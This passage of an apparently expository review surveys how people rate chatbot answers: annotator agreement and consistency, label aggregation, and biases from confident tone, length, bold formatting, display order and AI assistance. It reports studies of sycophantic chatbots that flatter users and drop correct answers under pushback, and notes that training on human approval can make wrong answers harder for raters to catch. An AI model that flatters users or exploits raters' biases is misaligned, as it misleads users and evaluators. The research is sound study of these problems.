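Chen and colleagues also removed some of the items that were likely to cause disagreement. Their guidelines treat three kinds of item as ungradable: highly subjective tasks, such as creative writing; questions beyond the annotators' knowledge; and pairs of answers that are too similar. Reviewers sent batches with low consistency back for another round of annotation. If the researchers calculated agreement after this step, the figures partly reflect the reviewers' work. Either way, the figures apply to the kinds of item that remained, and agreement is likely to be lower on a benchmark with many creative tasks.

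Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, provide chance-corrected figures for a different set of dimensions. They generated conversations between chatbots and AI models playing the part of users, then asked professionals in linguistics and computational linguistics to mark whether the chatbot had made each of eight kinds of mistake. Two annotators judged 100 conversations in each of four languages: English, Chinese, French and Portuguese. The ranges below are across languages:

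| Mistake | Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 94–96% | 0.74–0.84 |
| Unsafe | 93–98% | 0.55–0.82 |
| Lacks common sense | 91–98% | 0.42–0.66 |
| Lacks empathy | 90–97% | 0.39–0.54 |
| Uninterpretable | 76–100% | 0.33–1.00 |
| Irrelevant | 77–92% | 0.26–0.45 |
| Repetitive | 74–97% | 0.28–0.40 |
| Incoherent | 68–95% | 0.24–0.59 |

Mendonça and colleagues consider repetition more subjective than non-factual and unsafe content, and their annotators agreed on it less often. Average agreement across four languages was 83% for repetition and over 95% for non-factual and unsafe content. The difference is still large after correcting for chance, with an average alpha of 0.34 for repetition and 0.80 for non-factual content. They report agreement on repetition as over 74%, but that is the result for Portuguese, the lowest of the four languages.

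Percent agreement averages about 95% for both common sense and factual accuracy, but the alphas show that the annotators agreed much less about which conversations lacked common sense. Repetition in French is a more extreme case, with 97% agreement but an alpha of 0.39, and is an example of the kappa paradox. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports another example with an even wider gap, 95.57% agreement and an alpha of 0.101, for whether a chatbot explicitly mentions a relationship between itself and the user.

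Annotators can agree about facts partly because they can look them up. Mendonça and colleagues let their annotators check factual claims against outside sources, but annotators can't look up whether a chatbot repeats itself too much. The researchers later interviewed several annotators, who attributed their disagreements to personal opinion.

Annotators do not always agree closely about correctness. Hosking and colleagues' annotators reached an AC1 of only 0.64 for factual errors. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored, from 0 to 2, the answers of a chatbot that handles students' questions about university policy. For groundedness (whether the documents the chatbot retrieved support its answer), alpha was 0.894 and the raters were unanimous on 89.7% of items. For correctness, alpha was 0.687 and they were unanimous on only 55.8%. They often split between 1 and 2, which suggests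 they disagreed about how much credit a partly correct answer deserved rather than about whether it was right or wrong.

### The same person three days later

Two annotators might disagree because they want different things or because neither has a firm opinion. Asking each of them the same question again, known as test-retest, helps distinguish between these explanations.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied chatbots that remember facts about their users. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history, along with information about their lives. For each question, a model wrote one response using that information and another without it. Participants then compared the two responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

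Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices:

| First choice | Comparisons | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what a user wanted. They had also made their earlier choices only three days before, which left little time to forget them. Even so, they failed to repeat almost a third of those choices, including about a quarter of their strong preferences.

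The results do not mean that people answered at random. A slight preference that became "about the same" counted as a change, so someone answering at random would repeat an earlier preference less than 50% of the time. In the main study, 18% of the judgements were ties. Someone who chose ties that often and otherwise picked a side at random would repeat an earlier preference 41% of the time.

Strong preferences seem more stable than slight ones, but the sample is too small to be sure. The difference is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points, and the true margin is probably wider because only ten people made all the choices. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on strong preferences, which left 291 of 673 choices between responses. This makes the test cleaner but removes many of the close comparisons a company needs when choosing between two similar models.

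Self-agreement also gives a standard for judging agreement between people. Suppose someone would choose response A on 80% of occasions and B on the other 20%. The chance that two of their choices match is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

If two people each had an 80% chance of choosing the same response, they would agree with each other 68% of the time, as often as each would repeat their own choice. If they actually agreed 65% of the time, differences in taste could explain little of their disagreement. If each repeated their own choices 95% of the time with that same 65% agreement, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences between them. Both rates must be measured on the same items, so we can't use the 68% from the memory study to determine what caused the disagreements about persuasive arguments.

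### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent judgements in two existing datasets. One was PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with 21 AI models and scored the responses on a 100-point scale. Kirk and colleagues recruited internationally so that researchers could study how preferences differ between people and cultures. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, so cultural differences can't explain the inconsistencies they found.

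Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar prompts whose responses had been scored by the same participant, and counted a difference of at least 15 points between the two scores as a conflict. The median participant had conflicting scores on 56.4% of their pairs. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is normal rather than a problem with a few bad annotators.

That median is higher than the overall conflict rate of 19.9% (136 of 683 pairs). Both figures can be correct if people with few pairs had high conflict rates. Suppose two people have two pairs each, one of which conflicts, and a third person has 16 pairs, two of which conflict. The median rate is 50%, but only four of the 20 pairs (20%) conflict. The median would also be higher if it left out people without any conflicts. The overall figure is a safer summary because a rate based on one or two pairs is very unstable.

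In PRISM, 135 of the 136 conflicts involved identical prompts, so differences between prompts can explain at most one of them. Differences between responses could explain more. In 71 conflicts, just over half, the participant had scored two different responses, and one may really have been better, so these scores could be reasonable judgements. The other 65 conflicts involved identical responses, and in only 44 of those did both responses come from the same model.

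The 65 conflicts over identical responses are harder to explain away, but calculating a rate of inconsistency would also require the number of identical responses that participants scored consistently. In the 44 strictest cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average, and one participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one participant scored the same response 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The response was neutral about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which may have seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases suggested confusion or inattention, such as a score of 91 for a response that only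 repeated the user's words.

These categories depend on the researchers' opinion of what people could plausibly have a preference about. A careless click and a lack of opinion can produce the same pair of scores. The setting may also have affected the scores, because PRISM showed participants several models' responses to their opening message side by side. A participant with a stable preference might score a polite greeting 100 next to three clumsy ones and 50 next to three equally good ones, using the scale to compare the responses on the screen.

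The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100, rather than ratings of chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found conflicts in 35.7% of 673 comparisons, which came from seven pairs of similar prompts. The objection about similar prompts is stronger here, because the researchers considered four of the seven pairs to differ in harmfulness. A person who scored the more dangerous prompt in one of those pairs 20 points higher was probably right to do so.

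The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give better evidence. On these, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In a small additional survey, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording.

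Ghafouri and colleagues also found that more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency pushes harm ratings down. The limits of the scale could also explain this, because someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency could therefore favor people with extreme views. Demographic, political and psychological information poorly predicted who would be inconsistent, so companies can't easily avoid the problem through recruitment and have to repeat some items to detect it.

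### When disagreement is error and when it is taste

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank argues that researchers should study differences between annotators instead of treating them all as noise. Gordon and colleagues applied a similar idea in *Jury Learning* (2022), training a model to predict how each annotator would label an item so that a developer could choose whose views to represent and in what proportions. These predictions are useful only if annotators' judgements depend on something lasting, such as their values, experience or preferred style.

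Test-retest results are essential for interpreting disagreement between annotators. If one annotator consistently prefers short answers and another consistently prefers long ones, averaging their ratings hides a real difference between users. But a model trained on their individual choices will mostly learn noise if both annotators change their minds when they see the same pair again.

Annotators who score consistently can still disagree for reasons other than taste. Some may make the same mistake repeatedly, as when someone who has never heard of a snake plant calls it an aloe vera every time. Others may consistently apply different interpretations of the rubric. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three people who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive and practical, respectively. A developer can find such misunderstandings by asking annotators to explain a sample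 of their scores, and can fix them by rewriting the rubric. Only the disagreement that remains is good evidence of different tastes.

### Estimating a hidden true answer

Other researchers start from the opposite assumption, that each item has one true label and annotators are imperfect instruments for finding it. The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979 to estimate error rates among clinicians. It can be applied to any set of labels with enough overlap between annotators. For responses that are either correct or wrong, it works as follows:

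1. Make a first guess at the truth about each response, usually by taking the majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as true and estimate each annotator's error rates. This gives the share of wrong responses that they catch and the share of correct responses that they accept. Also estimate what share of all responses are wrong.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each response is wrong, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable.
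4. Repeat the second and third steps, now using probabilities instead of firm guesses, until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method has estimated that 30% of responses are wrong. Annotators A and B each catch 60% of wrong responses and accept 90% of correct ones, while C catches 95% and accepts 95%. A and B accept a new response, but C marks it as wrong. The two possibilities have these weights:

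wrong: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.046

correct: 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.028

The probability that the response is wrong is 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.028), or about 62%. C's reliability outweighs the majority.

This calculation assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the correct label, and that each annotator's error rates are the same for easy and difficult responses. Both assumptions are doubtful for chatbot responses, because many people can miss the same error when it is stated fluently and confidently.

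The method can go badly wrong in such cases. Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain errors. C looks everything up and catches all 20, while A and B rely on general knowledge and catch the same five. The majority vote therefore labels five responses as wrong and 95 as correct. Measured against these labels, A and B appear perfect, while C, the most careful annotator, appears the least reliable, having rejected 15 supposedly correct responses. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the method now estimates that A and B never miss an error.

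Mixing in responses with known answers can prevent this. They would show that A and B miss most errors and that C's objections are usually right. These responses need to include subtle mistakes, because A and B would pass a test with only obvious ones.

The same approach can estimate a hidden true preference from side-by-side choices. In one extension of the Bradley-Terry model, each annotator has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If P is the probability that a perfectly reliable annotator would choose the first response, this annotator chooses it with probability

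r × P + (1 − r) × (1 − P).

An annotator whose reliability r is 1 follows the shared preference, and one whose r is 0.5 chooses at random. The algorithm alternates between estimating each chatbot's strength and each annotator's reliability, much as the Dawid-Skene method alternates between estimating labels and error rates.

A reliability r of 0 describes an annotator who always leans the opposite way from the true preference, which becomes a problem when people have different tastes. Suppose 60 annotators always prefer the longer response and 40 always prefer the shorter one. The model will treat the majority's taste as the true preference and give the other 40 an r close to 0. It will then count each of their votes for a short response as evidence for the long one.

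More complex models can allow for several groups of annotators or items of different difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could capture many of the patterns they found. But they object that even with a better description of the noise, a developer can't tell whether an annotator had no preference or had one that depended on the context. An annotator without a preference adds no information, while one whose preference depends on context can still be informative if the context is realistic.

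### Fluency, richness and correctness

Of the rating dimensions, correctness best fits the assumption that there is a single true answer. If two out of three annotators call a snake plant an aloe vera, the majority is wrong, so annotators who disagree should look for evidence. If checking every response is too expensive, a developer can estimate annotators' reliability using known answers and send uncertain cases to an expert. The rubric still has to state how much a small error should lower the rating, because annotators can't settle that through research.

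Fluency covers both clear faults and matters of style. Proficient speakers can usually agree on whether a sentence is ungrammatical or impossible to understand, so it makes sense to treat disagreement about these faults as error. They may still differ over whether a response flows well or repeats itself too much, as the low alphas for repetition in MEDAL suggest. A company could ask annotators to mark specific faults and score style separately, which would also make better use of their time than another overall fluency score when nearly every response gets a 5.

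Richness depends most on taste. Even when a rubric specifies whether richness means more facts, fuller explanations or livelier writing, some people will want more of it than others. Suppose 60% of annotators give a detailed answer a 5 and 40% give it a 2. The average is 3.8, although nobody gave it a 4. Publishing the distribution would show that some people like the answer and others dislike it, and a developer could then let users choose how much detail they get. The panel should also resemble the intended users, because a different mix of annotators could reverse the ranking even if nobody made a mistake.

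## Experiments on what sways annotators

Annotators who agree closely may all be reacting to the same irrelevant feature of a response, such as a confident tone. Agreement statistics can't reveal this, so researchers test for it by changing one feature of the response or the task, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and checking whether the ratings change. Hosking and colleagues ran two early experiments on this problem in 2023.

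### Which errors lower an overall score

In the first experiment, four models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which made 900 responses once reference texts were added for comparison. One group of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gave overall scores using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked whether each response was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant, badly formatted or factually wrong. They also checked whether it refused a reasonable request, contradicted itself, misrepresented something in the prompt (which the researchers call inconsistency), or offered to do something a chatbot can't, such as make a phone call.

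Nobody could join both groups, so the checklist couldn't influence the first group's overall scores. The second group agreed much less about factual errors (an AC1 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94), probably because refusals are obvious, whereas finding a factual error takes research.

The researchers then used a regression to predict the first group's overall scores from the second group's error labels. Each error type's weight estimates how much the overall score drops when a response contains that error. Refusals had the largest weight, and factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. Four of the ten error types had no weight, but they were also the rarest, so the data provide little evidence about their effects.

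The weight for factual errors may be small because the first group didn't care much about them or didn't notice them. Either would be bad for a benchmark that relies on overall scores. Annotators need a rubric that puts correctness first if they don't care about errors, and time and sources to check responses if they don't notice them.

### The distractor test and the halo effect

Hosking and colleagues also included distractors, which were responses a model had written for a different prompt. Suppose the prompt asks how to make sloe gin, and one of the two responses explains how to patch a bicycle tire. That response is irrelevant, but this doesn't make its instructions any less accurate.

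Annotators rated the distractor below the other response over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked distractors down for irrelevance and inconsistency, and didn't penalize them for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in distractors, even though neither depends on the prompt and the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

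This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression of a response influences the scores for separate dimensions. The researchers suspect that annotators decided early on that a response was bad and then assumed it contained errors. Some annotators may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "a wrong answer to this question", but that wouldn't explain the extra self-contradictions. The effect appeared for two errors that take effort to verify, but not for refusals or repetition, which are easier to see. In a company benchmark, correctness is therefore the dimension whose score is most likely to be influenced by the others.

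High correlations between dimension scores would be weaker evidence of a halo effect, because a good response is often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between the scores that trained human raters gave essays on different traits. After an adjustment for essay quality, the correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.26. When the model used for the adjustment also included AI judges, the human figures rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. Estimates of halo from ordinary ratings therefore depend heavily on the method. The distractor test avoids this problem because moving a response to another prompt can't change whether it is true.

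One remedy is to have separate groups of annotators give overall scores and check for errors. The people who checked for errors in the 2023 experiment also gave overall scores, and these followed almost every error type more closely than the first group's scores did. Using separate groups prevented this priming, but whether that is desirable depends on the purpose of the benchmark, since a checklist can make annotators notice errors that they should have noticed anyway. One error label could still influence another, because the same people marked all ten. Preventing this would take a different group for each dimension. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several worked examples and trained annotators would reduce the halo effect, but they didn't test any of these.

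### Confident wording

In the second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two more were to use simple or complex language. The models wrote 1,500 responses in all, some without any style instruction. Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, errors, and how assertive and complex the responses were.

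A change of style can also change how many errors a model makes. The authors therefore checked 300 responses themselves and treated their own labels as an estimate of the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Style instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
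| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in confident responses, though the authors found about twice as many errors there as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at 57% of the authors' rate for cautious responses and 9% for confident ones. Inconsistency followed the same pattern. Crowdworkers reported it at a rate of 8.5% for cautious responses and 2.6% for confident ones, while the authors' rates were 14.6% and 19.3%. Whether the language was simple or complex made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

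The authors' rates come from small samples. With 300 responses and five styles, 24.6% is only about 14 responses. The authors also knew what they were testing and almost certainly noticed the tone of each response. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either sampling error or a modest bias in their labels to explain.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show which caused which, because a response may sound assertive partly because it is good. The style instructions give somewhat better evidence. Confident responses got slightly higher overall scores than those without a style instruction, and cautious responses got the lowest. But besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When asked about sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and described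 ordinary gin instead, which annotators had good reason to mark down.

Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human feedback, with Cohere's Command models. Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command at the same quality score. This suggests that training on human preferences increases assertiveness more than quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Researchers have since found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers harder for raters to spot.

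### Newer evidence on tone

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the PRISM study to talk with four models side by side. An AI model scored the responses on several traits, including opinionatedness, which meant committing to clear positions instead of hedging. With length and the other traits held constant, opinionatedness was not detectably related to participants' ratings, but it was weakly related to which model they ranked first.

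This is much weaker than a correlation of 0.68 would suggest, but the two results are compatible. A model can state obscure facts in an authoritative tone without giving an opinion. Many of the conversations were also about values, controversial topics or emotional wellbeing, where some people might welcome hedging. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), for example, seven people all agreed on which of two responses was more cautious and which was more direct, but five preferred the direct one and two the cautious one.

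A friendly tone can also make people less critical. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, randomly assigned 199 people a warm or neutral chatbot to help with six factual questions. The chatbot was wrong on half of them. Participants agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm, even though they could look things up.

Letting participants check sources was therefore not enough to fix the problem. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited, and checking depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others trusting the chatbot by default. Those who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose their own sources, so this doesn't prove that a second chatbot is the better way to check.

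### Length and formatting

In the 2023 experiments, annotators preferred longer responses up to the point where they became repetitive. Kirk and colleagues also found that each additional 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied its odds of being the participant's favorite by 1.57. With four otherwise equal responses, this would raise one response's chance from 25% to about 34%. The responses averaged only around 300 characters, so 100 more could easily have added something useful.

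*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested length more directly, with practicing lawyers as annotators. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. Lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. But that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a preference for length alone could have produced this result.

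The researchers therefore reversed the difference in length. If the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, they had the model write a new weaker version of about 1,800 words. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the new version in place of the old:

| | Excellent document wins |
|---|---|
| When it was longer | 70.3% |
| When it was shorter | 43.7% |
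| Average of the two | 57.0% |

The drop of 26.7 points has a 95% interval of 11.3 to 41.1. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the effects of length cancel out in the average. The excellent documents would then have an advantage of 7.0 points over an even split (interval 0.7 to 13.2) instead of 20.3, so length would account for about two-thirds of the original advantage.

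Some of the length effect may be a reasonable preference for substance, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions. The rewritten documents may also have been better in ways other than length. But lawyers were no more likely to choose the better document when the difference in length was larger, which suggests that they responded mostly to which document was longer. They also took a median of only 1.92 minutes per comparison, which is very little time to read two long documents.

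These results also complicate the argument for side-by-side comparison. Yang and colleagues had the same lawyers score other documents with detailed rubrics. The rubric scores put the documents in the intended order only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct choices, and took a median of 4.73 minutes each. Direct choices were faster and apparently more accurate, but part of their advantage could come from greater sensitivity to length.

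One tested remedy is to reverse the lengths and average the results, but this requires new responses. A simpler one is to adjust for length statistically. When Kirk and colleagues did this, one of their models no longer did significantly worse than the original in participants' choices and rankings, so it had done worse mostly because its responses were short. A model trained on each participant's earlier ratings kept a significant lead. Such adjustments can overcorrect, because they also discount useful content that made a response longer.

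The evidence on formatting is less direct. In votes on a French comparison site, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that heavier use of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, but models that use a lot of bold text may also write better responses in other ways. A controlled test would show different annotators the same words with and without the formatting.

### Display order

Response order matters much less to people than length does, at least when they have only a few responses to compare. Kirk and colleagues placed their four models in random positions on the screen. Participants gave the top rank to the model in the last position 28.6% of the time and to the model in each of the other positions about 24% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In another dataset with randomized positions, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*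 (2026) found that people chose the second of two responses almost exactly half the time. Both studies found much stronger order effects in AI judges.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between first and second responses. The annotators may have slightly favored the second position, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses, and only placing responses in random order can separate these explanations.

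An answer's position can matter more in a longer list. In 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began showing answers with equal scores in random order instead of by date. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose older answers when the site listed them first than when it placed them at random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, perhaps because fewer people read to the end.

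Showing responses in random order is an easy and effective way to keep position from biasing a benchmark's averages. It gives every model the same share of good and bad positions, although position can still affect an individual vote. If Kuaishou or Ant Group always showed one model in the same place, even a small order effect could be larger than a lead of 0.02 points.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, praise them and avoid challenging them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies of its effects, one using hypothetical conversations and the other live ones. Participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than less flattering ones, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

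*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% expected by chance, and the order in which people tried the chatbots made no difference. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice. Separate questions about understanding and usefulness revealed this difference, which the overall choice did not show.

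More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Participants gave neutral or affirming responses higher ratings for trust and competence than critical or openly sycophantic ones. In most conditions, they didn't find the most flattering responses warmer either.

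In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

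Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of a chatbot. One version was ordinary, one put accuracy first and two were sycophantic. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three test sets.

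The accuracy test and the discussions were separate, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed colder, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good in all four groups. A company that judged the versions only by user satisfaction would have rejected the accuracy-first one, even though it didn't detectably harm people's writing.

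Flattery probably affects hired annotators less when they judge answers to someone else's questions, since the praise isn't meant for them. But they may still reward it if they imagine what the user would like.

### Time, sources and AI assistance

The crowdworkers who missed many factual errors in 2023 had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes checking two responses for several kinds of error, which left little time to look up facts.

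In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave 475 raters an easier task: judging the accuracy of single sentences from Gemini's responses, using online research. Raters spent an average of about 2.4 minutes per sentence. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. The tasks are too different to compare precisely, but giving raters more time for each claim is an obvious thing to try.

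There is little direct evidence on time limits. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers identified the better document in 70.8% of comparisons in the slower half of their evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half. The lawyers chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful. Because the better document was nearly always longer, the figures also can't show whether extra time made lawyers rely less on length.

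AI assistance can help raters, depending on how it is presented. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that was right 87.7% of the time, and tested ten ways of showing its output to raters. Raters relied on the model too much when they saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence levels, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. The best arrangement let the model judge the sentences it was confident about, and gave human raters only the evidence for the rest. It was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the human raters had no assistance. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the verdicts and explanations made their judgements worse.

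Seeing a model's answer also tends to raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer and its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, while their confidence rose from 69% to 85%.

Companies sometimes have a model suggest labels and ask people to approve or correct them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster, but did make them more confident and pulled their labels toward the model's. Models appeared much more accurate when evaluated against these labels than against labels from unassisted people. For some labels, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56. An annotator who asks a chatbot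 for its opinion could introduce the same bias without the company knowing.

Asking people for their own judgement first can reduce this influence. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

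## What votes on public comparison sites reward

Public comparison sites collect far more judgements than controlled experiments, which rarely yield more than a few thousand. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' rising standards, notes that the site chooses which two models to compare and reveals their names only after the vote, so voters can't judge a model by its reputation.

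Nobody controls how the two answers on a public comparison site differ. The winner may be longer, better organized and more accurate, so researchers have to use statistics to estimate how much each difference affected the vote.

### How style adjustment works

Style adjustment estimates how chatbots would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. The research organization LMSYS introduced it in *Does style matter?* (2024) for Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low, and found that adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking.

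The method adds the differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model. If the chatbots have strengths a and b, the probability that a visitor votes for the first one's answer becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)).

Each d measures how much more of one feature the first answer has than the second, usually in standard deviations. The features include length, list items and bold text. Each coefficient c measures how strongly the corresponding feature is associated with winning. The method picks the strengths and coefficients that together best fit all the votes.

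If a feature has coefficient c, increasing it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by e^c. A length coefficient of 0.25, for example, multiplies the odds by 1.28, so if two chatbots were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the time. If a chatbot beats a rival in 60% of votes and its answers are always one standard deviation longer, removing the effect of length lowers its expected win rate to 54% and its lead on the chess-like scale from about 70 points to 27.

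A wordy chatbot sometimes gives a short answer, which makes it possible to separate the effect of length from the chatbot's strength. If it loses more often when its answer is short, the length coefficient goes up. If its answers were always longer than an opponent's by the same amount, votes between the two chatbots couldn't be used to separate these effects.

Length coefficients from different sites may not be comparable. Arena divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 200 words against 100 counts the same as 1,000 against 500. Researchers analyzing data from Compar:IA, the French government's comparison site, have used the plain difference, which makes the second gap five times as large as the first.

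### Why it can't separate bias from quality

Suppose visitors ask how to care for a snake plant, and answers with "let the soil dry first" in bold tend to win. If the bold text wins votes simply by catching the eye, style adjustment removes a bias. But chatbots that are better at identifying the most important step may also be more likely to put it in bold, and people may choose their answers because the advice is better. The coefficient for bold text would still be positive, and the adjustment would lower the ratings of the better chatbots.

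Features that researchers leave out cause similar problems. Refusals are usually short and have no lists, so voters who dislike refusals can appear to prefer longer responses. Arena later also adjusted for emotional tone, but acknowledged that a positive tone might itself be correlated with quality. The experiment in which lawyers compared documents with reversed lengths came closer to isolating the effect of length, because the researchers chose which document would be longer.

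### Bold text and varied vocabulary on Compar:IA

Compar:IA opened to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* analyzed about 137,000 of its French-language votes, leaving out ties, for answers from 116 models. It measured only the text on the screen at the time of the vote. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise with one standard deviation more of each feature, after allowing for which model wrote the answer:

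| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| List items | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have lists, headers and bold text, so a feature analyzed on its own gets credit for the effects of the others. The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety shrink least. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, so it hardly depends on an answer's total length. It may partly reflect substance, since an answer that names specific plant diseases uses more different words than one that repeats general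 advice.

These effects on a single vote are modest. An answer with 16.8% higher odds would win 54% of the time against an otherwise equal one. Adding length and language to the formatting features raised the share of votes the statistical model classified correctly from 63.5% to only 64.2%.

Much of the raw link between style and votes comes from differences between models. One standard deviation more bold text goes with 29.1% higher odds of winning, but only 11.0% after controlling for which model wrote each answer. The same control lowers the figure for more varied vocabulary from 32.3% to 16.8%, and for average sentence length from 23.7% to 2.3%. Long sentences therefore seem to be more a trait of popular models than a reason people vote for them.

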